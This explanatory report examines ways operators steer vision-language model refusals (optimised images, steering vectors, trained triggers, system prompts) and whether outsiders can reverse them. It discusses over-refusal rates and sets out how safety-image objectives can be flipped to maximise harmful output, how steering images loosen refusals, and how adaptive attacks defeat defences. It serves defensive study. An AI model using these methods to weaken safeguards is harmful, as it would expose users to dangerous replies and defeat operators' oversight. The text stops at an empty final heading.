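# Safety control channels and whether adversaries can use them too

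## How operators adjust what a model refuses, and the argument against it

Developers train AI language models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a weapon. Training sets how readily a model refuses, but no single setting suits every use. A hospital may want plain answers about drug overdoses that a homework app should withhold, and both may run on the same model. Companies therefore adjust refusals after training, using standing instructions, filter settings, code words and, in recent research, pictures. Each of these methods is also a possible weak point. If a picture can make a model stricter, a different picture might make it more permissive, and people outside the company can send pictures too.

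Suppose a company runs a public assistant on a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and writes text. The assistant refuses harmless questions and answers some harmful ones. The company computes a single image, and its software attaches that image to every request. The model then refuses fewer harmless questions and more harmful ones, without being retrained. Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed this method, called Magic Image, in *Reimagining Safety Alignment with an Image*. If a user also attaches an image, the model processes both, and the user's image may change what the model refuses too, perhaps in the direction the company was trying to prevent.

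### Operators, outsiders and what each can see

A control channel is any input or setting an operator can use to change how readily a deployed model refuses requests. The most common is the system prompt, the text a developer places before the user's messages. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) found in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* that system prompts mainly change how readily a model refuses, with smaller, less consistent effects on how well it distinguishes unsafe requests from safe ones.

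The operator is the party that deploys the model and has the right to set its safety behaviour. Often a different firm trained the model, and that firm may limit what the operator can change. For example, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, allows operators to expand or restrict the model's default behaviour within limits Anthropic sets.

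An outsider is anyone else whose text or images reach the model. Most outsiders are ordinary users who mean no harm. Some are not users but can alter documents or web pages that the model will read while it runs. The US standards institute NIST (2025) lists this among an attacker's possible capabilities in its taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning systems.

Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request. *DUAL-Bench* (2025), a test of vision-language models, uses the term for unwarranted refusals of answerable requests. When Xia and colleagues asked one model for Minnie Mouse's home address, it apologised that it could not access private information. A jailbreak is an input that causes the opposite error, in which the model answers a harmful request it would otherwise refuse.

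Whether an outsider can find such an input depends a good deal on their access to the model. White-box access means having the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its output, while black-box access means only being able to send inputs and read outputs. NIST defines white-box access more broadly, as full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and calls the range of cases in between "gray-box". Black-box access also varies, because some services return the probabilities behind the words along with the words themselves, which gives an attacker more information.

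Access to the weights does not always distinguish the operator from an outsider. If the company in the example runs an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, anyone can download the same file. If it rents a closed model over the internet, the company, like outsiders, has no weights and could not compute its image by the usual method.

### What the weights make possible

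That method uses gradients. To a computer an image is a grid of numbers, and a colour image of 1024 by 768 pixels holds about 2.4 million of them. Someone with the weights starts from any image, say a plain white one, pairs it with sample requests, and chooses the replies they would like the model to give. A score called the loss measures how improbable the model currently finds those replies. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number in the image, and each slope gives the direction and strength with which a small change in that number would move the loss. One step of optimisation adjusts all the numbers together:

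new value = old value − step size × slope

After many steps the image has drifted towards one that makes the chosen replies likely. The weights have stayed the same throughout.

Xia and colleagues chose refusals for their harmful samples and answers for their harmless ones, but the calculation does not depend on that choice. An attacker would choose different replies and could run the same calculation, though it might not produce an image that works well.

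Images suit this method because, as NIST notes, their values vary continuously, so gradient methods apply to them directly. Words are discrete, so optimising a phrase also requires some kind of search over whole-word substitutions.

An outsider with black-box access cannot compute the slopes, because doing so requires the model's weights. They can instead send variations of an input and watch the replies, or optimise an input on an open-weight model and hope it transfers, meaning that it also works on another model. Because of this possible transfer, NIST regards open-weight models as a feasible starting point for attacks on closed systems. Its evidence concerns strings of text, however, and images could behave differently.

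### The argument in three premises

The argument against a control channel runs as follows.

1. The channel can loosen the model's safeguards as well as tighten them.
2. Outsiders can find an input that loosens them.
3. The system cannot tell the operator's input from theirs.

If all three hold, outsiders can use the channel as well as the operator can.

The first premise looks likely for the company's image, because the calculation works much the same way in either direction. The second depends on access and effort, and the operator would struggle to disprove it. Cryptographers can often prove, under stated conditions, that an attacker will fail. NIST points out that widely used machine-learning algorithms have no comparable proofs, and that most defences against attacks on them are used because they seem to work in practice. An operator's report that no outsider has found an input that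 loosens refusals therefore covers only the searches people have tried.

The third premise has a general reason behind it. NIST traces many weaknesses of language-model applications to data and instructions reaching the model through the same channel. It likens this to SQL injection, an old attack on websites in which text typed into a form runs as a database command.

The company's server can distinguish the image it attached from the one the user uploaded, so "cannot tell" needs qualifying. But recording who sent an image doesn't stop its pixels from affecting the model. For the third premise to fail in a way that protects anyone, the system must make an input's effect depend on its sender, for instance by discarding users' images or by accepting changes to the refusal setting only from the operator's account.

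### When only some of the premises hold

The second premise can be true only if the first is, because a loosening input must exist in the channel before anyone can find it. That leaves a few combinations to consider.

Suppose the first two hold and the third fails, so that a loosening input exists and outsiders have it, but it has no effect when they send it. The operator can then publish the input without much worry. The remaining risk is that someone steals the operator's account or credentials, which is an ordinary security problem with standard remedies.

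If instead the first and third hold and the second fails, the system will act on the right input from anyone, but only the operator has that input. A password works this way. The protection depends entirely on how hard the input is to find, so a single leak removes it for every user.

If the first premise fails while the third holds, outsiders can use the channel, but the worst they can do is make the model refuse too much. Anthropic bases part of its guidance for Claude on this asymmetry between loosening and tightening. When text in a user's message is presented as coming from the operator and Claude can't verify it, Anthropic says Claude should be wary of giving it more than user-level trust. Claude can be less wary if the text asks for more caution. In Anthropic's example, the system prompt permits cursing, and supposed operator text in the user's turn forbids it. Claude can stop cursing,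 because it would do so even if the request came from the user.

A tighten-only channel also has risks. An outsider who can insert an input into someone else's request can make the assistant useless to that person. And if the operator depends on the channel for safety, an outsider who can cancel the operator's input returns the model to its less strict default.

When the first premise holds alone, the operator has what it wanted, a control that moves both ways and that nobody else can work.

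Even if all three premises hold, the damage depends on what the channel can change. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* describes filters that developers can adjust for four categories of harm, including harassment and hate speech, and core protections against severe harms, such as child exploitation, that they cannot adjust. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) similarly distinguishes defaults, which developers and users may override, from hard rules, which they may not. An outsider who took over the operator's settings could change only what the operator can, provided the fixed rules hold. There is no such assurance for an optimised image, because it acts directly on the model's computation and does not depend on permissions.

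### Exposure the operator adds, and exposure that existed already

All three premises can be true of a channel without giving the operator a reason to remove it, because the model may have been open to the same inputs before the operator did anything.

In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) sent 17 open-weight models 1,319 harmless requests that sound risky and 655 harmful ones, each with and without a blank white image attached. None of the requests mentions an image. They tested five of the models with a reasoning mode both off and on, for 22 settings in all. The blank image clearly changed how readily the model refused in 17 settings, making 10 stricter and 7 looser. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 61.8% to 29.3% in one version of LLaVA-1.5 and from 48.2% to 23.8% in Pixtral-12B.

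Nobody had optimised that image, and no operator had set up a channel. The experiment assumed a user who has no access to the model's weights, sends each request once, and can do nothing more sophisticated than attach a file. It covered open models with no filters around them, so the figures may not carry over to commercial services. Zhang and colleagues also counted refusals without grading how harmful the answers were, so an attacker's real gain could be smaller than the fall in refusals. But any of the looser models is exposed as soon as a service lets users upload pictures.

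Zhang and colleagues conclude that attack researchers should compare an image with a blank one before attributing weakened refusals to its content. The exposure an operator adds with a control channel should be measured the same way, as the difference between what outsiders can do with the channel in place and what they could do without it.

For the company in the example, the answer depends on whether users could already upload images. If they could, hostile images were already a threat, and Xia and colleagues themselves cite earlier work that optimised images to jailbreak models. Removing the company's image would leave that threat in place and lose whatever protection the image provides. If the assistant took only text, and the company's server adds the image while users still send only text, outsiders get no new way to send pixels. The company creates a new risk if it opens image uploads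 to everyone to make the method work.

An operator who trains a code word into a model to control its refusals creates an opening that wasn't there before. If an outsider later discovers the word and uses it to switch off refusals, the operator could have avoided this by not adding the word. When an input could already switch off refusals without such training, the operator should protect that input, whether or not the operator also uses it as a control.

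### The channels

Operators have, or researchers have proposed, six broad kinds of control channel, and the premises do not fit them all equally well.

- An operator can attach a steering image, whose optimised pixels change a model's behaviour across many requests.
- Anyone running the model can alter its internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to a reply; *When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026) describes suppressing or amplifying refusal along a single direction in them, with the weights, the image and the prompt all left alone.
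- A developer can train in a trigger, a word, phrase or pattern that activates some behaviour only when it appears in the input; security researchers call this a backdoor, and Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor4Good*, propose it as a safety switch.
- Secret keys put a similar mechanism behind a password, as in the systems that Li and colleagues survey, where a model holds back some of its knowledge or abilities until a user supplies the right string.
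- Message roles rank instructions by their source, so that under the "chain of command" that OpenAI describes, a model should follow the higher authority when OpenAI, a developer and a user disagree.
- Controls outside the prompt never pass through the model's text input at all: with Google's *Safety settings*, a developer makes filtering more or less restrictive by sending a threshold for each category of harm as a separate field of the request.

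## Images optimised to change what a model refuses

Xia and colleagues designed Magic Image, the method behind the public assistant's image, to reduce jailbreaks and over-refusal, and to let one model serve operators with different rules on topics such as politics or health. Each operator would attach an image made for its own rules. An operator with permissive rules would need an image that makes the model answer more, so the design already relies on images being able to reduce refusals.

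### The two-part loss

To make an image, Xia and colleagues first collect the replies they want. For jailbreaks, these are clear refusals. For harmless questions that the model had refused, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program), they add context that makes the innocent meaning obvious, for instance that the questioner is a beginner learning to program. They keep the answer that a language model then gives. The optimisation pairs a jailbreak with a harmless question and adjusts the pixels to lower a combined loss:

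total loss = λ₁ × (loss on refusing the jailbreak) + λ₂ × (loss on answering the harmless question)

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so giving more weight to refusing jailbreaks means giving less to answering harmless questions.

XSTest is a set of 250 harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. On LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral, Magic Image cut XSTest refusals from 14% to 2% and raised refusals of hand-written jailbreaks from 41% to 61%. On Qwen2-VL, XSTest refusals fell from 27.2% to 5.6% and jailbreak refusals rose from 71.5% to 77%. On InternVL2.5, XSTest refusals fell from 20% to 0.8%, but jailbreak refusals rose only slightly, from 89.6% to 90.5%. A reply to a jailbreak counted as a refusal only if it contained nothing harmful, so a higher rate means fewer attacks worked. For harmless requests, the researchers counted refusals by searching the replies for phrases such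 as "I'm sorry".

These figures compare the optimised image with no image at all. Xia and colleagues also compared it with a blank image, as Zhang and colleagues recommend. The table gives the average refusal rate over their three sets of harmless requests and their three sets of jailbreaks.

| Model | Requests | No image | Blank image | Magic Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral | Harmless | 14.8% | 10.5% | 4.5% |
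| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral | Jailbreaks | 36.7% | 45.3% | 65.5% |
| Qwen2-VL | Harmless | 44.5% | 40.5% | 21.2% |
| Qwen2-VL | Jailbreaks | 85.3% | 83.3% | 88.2% |
| InternVL2.5 | Harmless | 27.5% | 8.8% | 2.9% |
| InternVL2.5 | Jailbreaks | 91.2% | 78.7% | 91.8% |

On LLaVA, a plain white image accounts for about 30% of the rise in jailbreak refusals. On InternVL2.5, it accounts for most of the fall in over-refusal, but it also reduced jailbreak refusals by 12.5 points. Optimising the image reversed that drop, which is why Magic Image appears to have almost no effect on safety on InternVL2.5 when compared with using no image.

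Xia and colleagues also optimised images using only one of the loss's two parts. On LLaVA, either part alone reduced refusals of harmless questions and increased refusals of jailbreaks. The part for answering harmless questions brought these rates to 6.3% and 49.4%, and the part for refusing jailbreaks brought them to 7.2% and 55.8%. On Qwen2-VL, an image optimised only to get harmless questions answered cut refusals of those questions from 44.5% to 26.3%, but it also cut jailbreak refusals from 85.3% to 79.4%. A blank image accounts for about two points of the drop in jailbreak refusals, and the optimisation accounts for the rest. This drop was unintended, and the training replies included no answer to a harmful request.

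Xia and colleagues say that Magic Image has little effect on a model that is insensitive to images, and that it works poorly when a model's usual way of replying is far from the replies in the training set. Both limits probably apply to attackers too, since they would rely on the same sensitivity.

### UniGuard and the attacks that came before it

When a user's request already contains a picture, the operator can alter that picture instead of attaching another. Oh, Jin and colleagues (2024) proposed this in *UNIGUARD*, a year before Magic Image. Their software adds the same pattern of noise to every picture a user sends. They chose the pattern to make a list of 574 harmful sentences as unlikely as possible for the model to generate. A cap on how far any pixel may change keeps the picture recognisable. The method also appends a short safety text to the request.

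Oh and colleagues tested UniGuard on LLaVA-1.5 using attack images, made with a method other researchers published in 2023, and text prompts that tend to draw out abusive language. They counted an attack as successful if an automatic scorer rated the reply as toxic, threatening, profane or similar, so the results provide little evidence about instructions for dangerous tasks. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 81.6% without a defence to 25.2% with UniGuard's noise and an optimised safety text together.

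At the strongest reported setting, the noise alone left 38.8% of attacks succeeding, compared with 39% for blurring the picture and 37.7% for compressing it. Attack images depend on precise pixel values, so almost any change to those values will weaken the attack. The optimised noise may have done no more than disturb the pixels in this way, although it worked better when combined with the text.

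The noise can also make the model worse at visual tasks. Oh and colleagues found almost no loss on one set of questions about pictures, where accuracy went from 82% to 81.8%. *DAVSP* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger loss on a broader test of visual skills, where Qwen2-VL scored 63.2 without a defence and 32 with UniGuard. The method proposed in *DAVSP* shrinks the user's picture but otherwise leaves it intact, and puts an optimised border around it. With the border, the model scored 61.6.

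### Images that imitate a steering vector

Neither Magic Image nor UniGuard was built to loosen a model's refusals of harmful requests, so neither directly tests whether the channel works in both directions. Phute and Balakrishnan (2025), in *VISOR*, made images for both. They started from a steering vector, a direction that someone running the model adds to its internal activations to shift its behaviour. Adding one requires control of the running model. Phute and Balakrishnan looked for an image that would produce nearly the same activations, so that anyone able to send a picture could get the same effect. In one line, they look for the image x that minimises

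the distance between h(x, p) and h(x₀, p) + αv

Here h is the model's activations, p the text of the request, x₀ a neutral image, v the steering vector and α its strength. The distance is summed over many requests, so one image should work for all of them. The model's weights are needed to make the image but not to use it.

In a second version, *VISOR++*, Balakrishnan and Phute (2025) tested two models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and IDEFICS2-8B. The refusal score in the table below runs from 0 to 1, and a higher score means the model leans more towards refusing.

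| Method | IDEFICS2, loosening | IDEFICS2, tightening | LLaVA-1.5, loosening | LLaVA-1.5, tightening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.520 | 0.520 | 0.643 | 0.643 |
| System prompt | 0.565 | 0.832 | 0.698 | 0.824 |
| Steering vector | 0.300 | 0.817 | 0.334 | 0.934 |
| Image made for that model | 0.231 | 0.940 | 0.417 | 0.831 |
| One image made for both models | 0.290 | 0.909 | 0.353 | 0.799 |

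On IDEFICS2, the images moved the score further in both directions than the steering vectors they were optimised to imitate, but on LLaVA-1.5 the vectors had the larger effect. The system prompt meant to loosen refusals, which told the model to assume people had valid reasons for asking, slightly raised the score on both models. But Balakrishnan and Phute tried only one system prompt in each direction, so a better-written one might have had a larger effect.

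This is the most direct evidence for the first premise, that the channel can loosen safeguards as well as tighten them. The same researchers used the same method on the same model and moved the same score both ways. They compared the results against a plain grey image with some noise, so the shifts were not just the effect of including a picture. The steering images also barely changed general ability. Across about 14,000 exam questions on other subjects, LLaVA-1.5 scored 0.492 with them and 0.491 without. An operator who tests the assistant only on ordinary questions would not notice that someone had loosened its refusals.

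Each test question offers two answers, one that refuses and one that complies. The score is the probability the model gives to the refusing answer divided by the total it gives to both, averaged over fewer than 140 questions. A model could favour the complying answer on this test and still refuse when it has to write the full reply itself, so IDEFICS2's score of 0.231 doesn't mean it would write out harmful instructions 77% of the time.

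The scores also seem sensitive to the set-up. In the first paper, the loosening system prompt lowered LLaVA-1.5's score from 61.6 to 57 on a scale of 100. In the second, the same prompt raised it from 0.643 to 0.698. Differences of about five points are probably not worth interpreting, but the shifts on IDEFICS2 are far larger.

### Swapping the targets

Anyone who has the model's weights can reverse these methods by changing the optimisation target. With Magic Image, an attacker would replace the refusals in the first part of the loss with compliant replies and leave the rest of the calculation unchanged.

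With UniGuard the reversal amounts to a minus sign. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences for models that read images, gives the general form of an attack by optimised image. Leaving out the accompanying text, the two goals are:

UniGuard: minimise Σ log p(harmful sentence | image + noise)

Attack: minimise −Σ log p(harmful sentence | image)

Here p is the probability the model gives to a harmful sentence, and Σ adds up the results over a list of such sentences. Minimising the negative of a number is the same as maximising the number. Optimisation is therefore used to find pixels that change the probability of harmful text in both methods, with UniGuard lowering it and the attack raising it.

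In VISOR++, Balakrishnan and Phute also used the steering vector's sign to control refusal, multiplying the vector by +1 to increase refusals and by −1 to reduce them.

Zhang, Li and colleagues optimise their safety border using a direction in the model's activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. To test the direction, they pushed the activations of LLaVA-1.5-13B both ways along it. On one set of harmful requests, pushing one way raised the share the model resisted from 90.1% to 95.1%, and pushing the other way lowered it to 73.7%. The signal that trains their border could evidently also train an image that loosens refusals, although they changed the activations directly and did not make such an image.

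Phute and Balakrishnan's results give an operator little reason to hope that loosening a model's refusals is harder than tightening them. The researchers describe their control as symmetric, but in their first paper the loosening image lowered LLaVA-1.5's score from 61.6 to 36.2, about seven times the shift from the tightening image, which raised it only to 65.1. In their second paper the two shifts on that model were much closer, and on IDEFICS2 the tightening image had the larger effect.

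The operator also cannot prevent the reversal through the design of its own image, because the attacker needs only the model's weights, not the operator's image, training examples or choice of λ₁ and λ₂. Xia and colleagues found that a fifth of their training data gave most of the benefit on LLaVA, with an average jailbreak refusal rate of 62.8%, compared with 65.2% for the full set. An attacker might also need only a small set of examples, but none of these studies tested that.

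An attacker without the model's weights would have to rely on images optimised on other models, and VISOR++ images had only small effects on models they were not optimised for.

### Whether the operator's image makes attacks easier

The operator can reply that a service which accepts pictures was exposed to hostile images anyway. At least in this line of work, jailbreak images did exist before safety images. Oh and colleagues designed their noise to counter an attack that other researchers had already published, and they optimised the noise using one of that attack's images.

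UniGuard adds the same noise to every picture, so someone who obtained that noise could in principle subtract it from a picture before sending it. The operator's software would then add the noise back, largely cancelling the protection. The model would return to its default behaviour but become no more permissive than that. A separate image or a border is harder to cancel this way because it does not overlap the user's pixels. Oh and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that only developers and administrators can see the protected input.

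The reply also does not show that the protection works. An operator who attaches Magic Image so that the model refuses more jailbreaks needs those refusals to hold when people try to get around them.

### Attackers who know about the image

Security researchers distinguish static tests from adaptive ones. A static test uses a fixed collection of attacks prepared without the defence in mind. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows how the defence works and keeps changing the attack until it succeeds. For a safety image, an adaptive attacker would have the operator's image and optimise text or another picture with it in place.

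None of the studies of safety images clearly reports a test against attacks designed around the image. Xia and colleagues used fixed sets of text jailbreaks. Some were written by hand, and the others were optimised by computer against language models without Magic Image attached. Some types of hand-written jailbreak were held back from the image's optimisation, and LLaVA's refusals of these rose from 55% to 76.5%, which shows that the image copes with unfamiliar attacks of a familiar general kind. Oh and colleagues used ready-made attack images and assumed that attackers could not see the guardrail.

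Zhang, Li and colleagues came closest to an adaptive test. They exclude attackers who hold the model's weights from their threat model, arguing that such attacks rarely apply to online services. They still ran a small stress test with that access, optimising attack images for 100 harmful requests. LLaVA-1.5-13B resisted 93% with the safety border and 81% with a border of random pixels, which shows that the optimised border added some protection. But they do not state whether the attack took the border into account, and if it did not, this was another static test.

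The two VISOR papers include no attacks on a defended model, and the first leaves defence against hostile steering images to future work. A post for the security company HiddenLayer, *Visual Input based Steering for Output Redirection (VISOR)*, describes the situation that most needs testing. In it, Balakrishnan and Phute (2025) imagine a car manufacturer whose service assistant attaches a safety image to every turn of a conversation, and an unauthorised repair shop that sends the same kind of assistant a photograph with a hidden steering pattern. They treat these as separate uses of one technique and do not discuss what the model would do if it received both images together.

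Defences for text have had tougher tests, and most did badly. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted attacks to each of 12 published defences, using automated searches and a competition with more than 500 people. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the papers that introduced them had reported success rates near zero. Against two defences that mark or repeat trusted text, attacks from a standard collection succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.

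All 12 defences protect against hostile text, and none is a safety image. The nearest equivalent is RPO, defensive text that its designers optimised to prevent harmful replies, much as Xia and colleagues optimised their pixels. Two adaptive attacks on RPO succeeded 98% and 96% of the time. Nasr and colleagues also noticed no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with and without defensive prompts like this one.

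Their results are also relevant to UniGuard's assumption of secrecy. One of the 12 defences, MELON, depends partly on a hidden prompt that the attacker is not supposed to know. Attackers who knew nothing about the defence succeeded 76% of the time, and those who knew how it worked succeeded 95%. Keeping the prompt hidden helped somewhat, but not enough for an operator to rely on it.

An image defence could do better than these, but there are reasons to expect it to do worse. Nasr and colleagues describe gradient attacks on text as unreliable, partly because small changes in wording have unpredictable effects. In earlier research on images, simple gradient methods broke defences reliably and with little computation. Much of that research tested image classifiers, which are simpler than conversational models. Even so, an attacker who can upload a picture to the assistant can use the kind of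 input on which gradient methods work best.

One approach from the same history did make image systems more robust. Researchers generated new attacks throughout training, each aimed at the current version of the system. Nasr and colleagues contrast this with training against a fixed set of attacks, which fails against new ones. Magic Image and UniGuard both used fixed sets. An operator could instead update the attacks as the safety image improves, but it is unclear how much a single image could achieve, because the earlier training changed the weights of the whole system and optimising a safety image changes only the image.

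Magic Image would still have a use if it failed under adaptive attack. Part of its purpose is to stop the model refusing harmless questions, and people who ask those questions have no reason to attack it. An operator could use the image only for that and rely on other protections against jailbreaks. The operator would still have to check how the image affects responses to harmful requests, because on Qwen2-VL the image optimised only for harmless questions made jailbreaks more likely to succeed.

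## Moving a refusal threshold versus judging requests better

When a control channel raises the share of harmful requests a model refuses, the model may have become more willing to refuse all requests, or better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. An operator needs to know which has happened, because a general willingness to refuse is probably as easy to lower as to raise. To find out, the operator has to measure refusals of harmless requests as well.

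### Separation and threshold

Signal detection theory measures a shift in a model's refusal threshold separately from a change in how well the model tells harmful requests from harmless ones. The theory assumes that the model internally scores each request for apparent harm and refuses when the score passes a threshold. Harmful requests score higher on average, but the two groups' scores overlap. For example, a beginner's question about killing a Python process may score higher than a politely worded request for something dangerous.

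Separation, written d', is the distance between the average scores of the two groups. The threshold, written c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between those averages. Nobody observes the scores themselves, so researchers work backwards from H, the share of harmful requests refused, and F, the share of harmless requests refused:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre. That percentage of the area under the curve lies to the left of the position, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1, z(98%) is about 2 and z(16%) is about −1. The conversion is needed because the same threshold movement changes a percentage less when it is near 0 or 100. For example, a movement that raises refusals from 50% to 84% would raise them only from 84% to 98% if repeated.

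A d' of 0 means the model refuses harmful and harmless requests at the same rate. A higher c makes the model looser, because a request must look worse before the model refuses it.

*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the example of a jury, where instructions about reasonable doubt change how willing jurors are to convict, but not how well they distinguish guilty defendants from innocent ones. Moving a threshold always reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. Jurors can convict more of the guilty and fewer of the innocent only if they get better at telling them apart. An operator who wants both fewer jailbreaks and less over-refusal therefore needs a system that better distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

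The formulas assume that both groups of scores follow bell curves of equal width. If they don't, d' can change even when only the threshold has moved. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that this assumption can't be tested with yes-or-no answers, such as refusals. In *Represented but misread* (2026), changes meant to bias models towards one answer moved the threshold and left separation approximately unchanged, which gives some indirect support for using the theory on language models.

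*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* tested eight kinds of instruction, each at three levels of detail, and found that they mostly moved the refusal threshold. The average threshold was 0.55 under prompts that favoured answering and 0.30 under prompts that favoured refusing, with all 13 models moving in that direction. Adding exact conditions and a default for uncertain cases made the models stricter, lowering the average threshold from 0.51 to 0.36, but did not reliably change how well they separated requests they should refuse from those they should answer.

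### What a blank image changes

The blank-image experiment by Zhang and colleagues measured both kinds of refusal. The requests came from OR-Bench, a public test of over-refusal. One harmless request asks how to create a convincing online persona for a prank. With text alone, the models refused between 3.5% and 87.4% of the harmless requests, so the rate could rise or fall.

The blank image clearly shifted the threshold in 17 settings. In 14 of them, refusal rates for harmless and harmful requests both changed clearly, and the two rates moved in the same direction each time, as expected from a threshold shift. Across all 22 settings, separation fell in 8, rose in 3 and did not clearly change in 11. A second AI judge agreed with the first on 95.3% of about 86,000 replies, so the result does not depend on how one judge classified refusals.

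The clearest example is LLaVA-1.5-7B-Clean, an open model with 7 billion weights.

| | Text only | With blank image |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused, H | 61.8% | 29.3% |
| Harmless requests refused, F | 20.9% | 4.8% |
| z(H) | 0.30 | −0.54 |
| z(F) | −0.81 | −1.66 |
| Separation, d' | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| Threshold, c | 0.25 | 1.10 |

With text only, separation is 0.30 − (−0.81) = 1.11, and the threshold is −(0.30 − 0.81)/2, or about 0.25. With the image, separation is −0.54 − (−1.66) = 1.12, and the threshold is −(−0.54 − 1.66)/2 = 1.10. The threshold rose by 0.85 standard deviations and separation rose by 0.01.

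The image shifted the model's refusal threshold, so the model refused fewer harmful and harmless requests alike. Someone who tested only harmful requests would conclude that the image had badly damaged the model's safeguards, while someone who tested only harmless ones would conclude that it had nearly cured over-refusal.

Qwen3-VL-2B moved in the opposite direction, with refusals of harmless requests rising from 40% to 74.1% and refusals of harmful ones from 90.1% to 96.8%.

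Zhang and colleagues then varied the picture. Across the 22 settings, the shifts from one ordinary photograph had a correlation of 0.97 with those from the blank image, where 1 would be a perfect match. With twenty different photographs, the correlation was 0.93. In the 15 settings with a clear shift where they also resized the blank image or sent several, the direction of the shift never reversed.

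An image also makes the input longer, so the researchers tried neutral filler text of the same length. In 11 of those 15 settings, the filler moved the threshold far less than the image did or moved it the opposite way. In the other 4, the added length could explain the whole effect.

A user who uploads a holiday photo with an unrelated question may therefore find the model stricter or looser than it was when the operator tested it with text. Zhang and colleagues could not explain why a given model becomes stricter or looser, so the operator has to test each one.

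### Why other studies missed the shift

In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They tested ten vision-language models and found that refusal depends mainly on the text of the request, not the image. Zhang and colleagues call this incorrect.

Part of the disagreement comes from the requests. Five of the ten models refused more than 90% of the direct harmful requests under every image condition, and with text alone no model refused more than 6.1% of the safe requests, which were ordinary ones. That left little room for those five models to refuse more harmful requests or for any model to refuse fewer safe ones, so a threshold can move a long way while the percentages barely change. Even so, a blank image raised Qwen3-VL-2B's refusals of harmful requests from 85.6% to 95.6%. Li and colleagues treated that model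 as an exception, but Zhang and colleagues found a large shift in the same direction.

The two results are also more compatible than Zhang and colleagues suggest. In all 22 of their settings, the blank image shifted the threshold by less than the separation between harmful and harmless text. The text matters more, as Li and colleagues say, but the image can still change the outcome for a large share of requests.

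The same problem affects some research on activations. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), suppressing a model's refusal direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%, while refusals of harmless ones stayed at 0%. A pure threshold shift would look the same here as a weaker ability to separate harmful from harmless requests, because refusals of harmless requests were already at 0% and could not fall further.

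### Where the image acts

Zhang and colleagues also examined the internal workings of five models, which process their input from left to right. An image placed after the request therefore doesn't change the internal numbers for the request's words. The threshold still shifted clearly in 14 of the 19 settings with that order, so the image must act later in those cases, near the point where the model starts its reply.

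To check this, the researchers prevented each model from using the image when processing anything that came after it. MiMo-VL refused 93.9% of harmful requests with text alone, 67.9% with the image, and 96% with the image present but blocked. Blocking undid at least part of the shift in four of the five models, and the result for the fifth was unclear.

They also used a finding from *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) that text models represent the harmfulness of a request and the decision to refuse it along two different internal directions. Pushing a model along the refusal direction tends to make it refuse without reversing its judgement of harm. In three of the five vision-language models, the blank image had already moved the refusal signal before the reply began. In the other two, refusals changed without any change in that signal.

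In the last test, on Qwen3-VL-8B, the researchers measured the average change that the blank image made to the model's internal state at the end of the prompt. Adding that change to text-only requests raised refusals from 44 to 65 out of 100 harmless requests. Subtracting it from requests with the image lowered refusals from 81 to 64. Random changes of the same size had no clear effect. The measured change therefore worked in both directions, but subtracting it undid only part of the image's effect, and the model still refused more often than with text alone.

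### Magic Image measured the same way

Magic Image, the optimised image from Xia and colleagues, did something different. They did not calculate separation or threshold, but their published refusal rates are enough to do so. On LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral, in the experiment that compared the parts of their loss, refusals of harmless requests fell from 14.76% to 4.62% and refusals of jailbreaks rose from 36.73% to 65.16%. The formulas give:

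Without an image: d' = −0.34 − (−1.05) = 0.71 and c = −(−0.34 − 1.05)/2 ≈ 0.69

With Magic Image: d' = 0.39 − (−1.68) = 2.07 and c = −(0.39 − 1.68)/2 ≈ 0.65

Separation nearly tripled and the threshold barely moved. The next table gives the same calculation for all three main models, with a blank image for comparison.

| Model | Measure | No image | Blank image | Magic Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
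| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral | Separation | 0.71 | 1.13 | 2.07 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral | Threshold | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2-VL | Separation | 1.18 | 1.20 | 1.98 |
| Qwen2-VL | Threshold | −0.45 | −0.36 | −0.19 |
| InternVL2.5 | Separation | 1.95 | 2.15 | 3.28 |
| InternVL2.5 | Threshold | −0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |

Magic Image made InternVL2.5 more accurate and less inclined to refuse, but a blank image reduced refusals just as much. Compared with using a blank image, optimising the image raised separation by 0.8 to 1.1 on the three models and moved the threshold by less than 0.2.

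These figures depend on how the replies were scored, as well as on the assumption of equal bell curves. Xia and colleagues looked for refusal phrases in replies to harmless requests but for harmful content in replies to jailbreaks. A confused or irrelevant reply would therefore count as a success in both groups, which could exaggerate the gain in separation.

The rates are also averages over sets of requests that gave different results. If the calculation for LLaVA uses only XSTest and the hand-written jailbreaks, separation rises from 0.85 to 2.33 and the model becomes looser by 0.23. If it uses only the OR-Bench requests and the computer-optimised jailbreaks, separation rises from 0.05 to 1.60 and the model becomes stricter by 0.52. The gain in separation looks solid because it is about 1.5 either way, but the threshold looks steady partly because the averages combine movements in opposite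 directions.

### Whether an outsider can reverse each change

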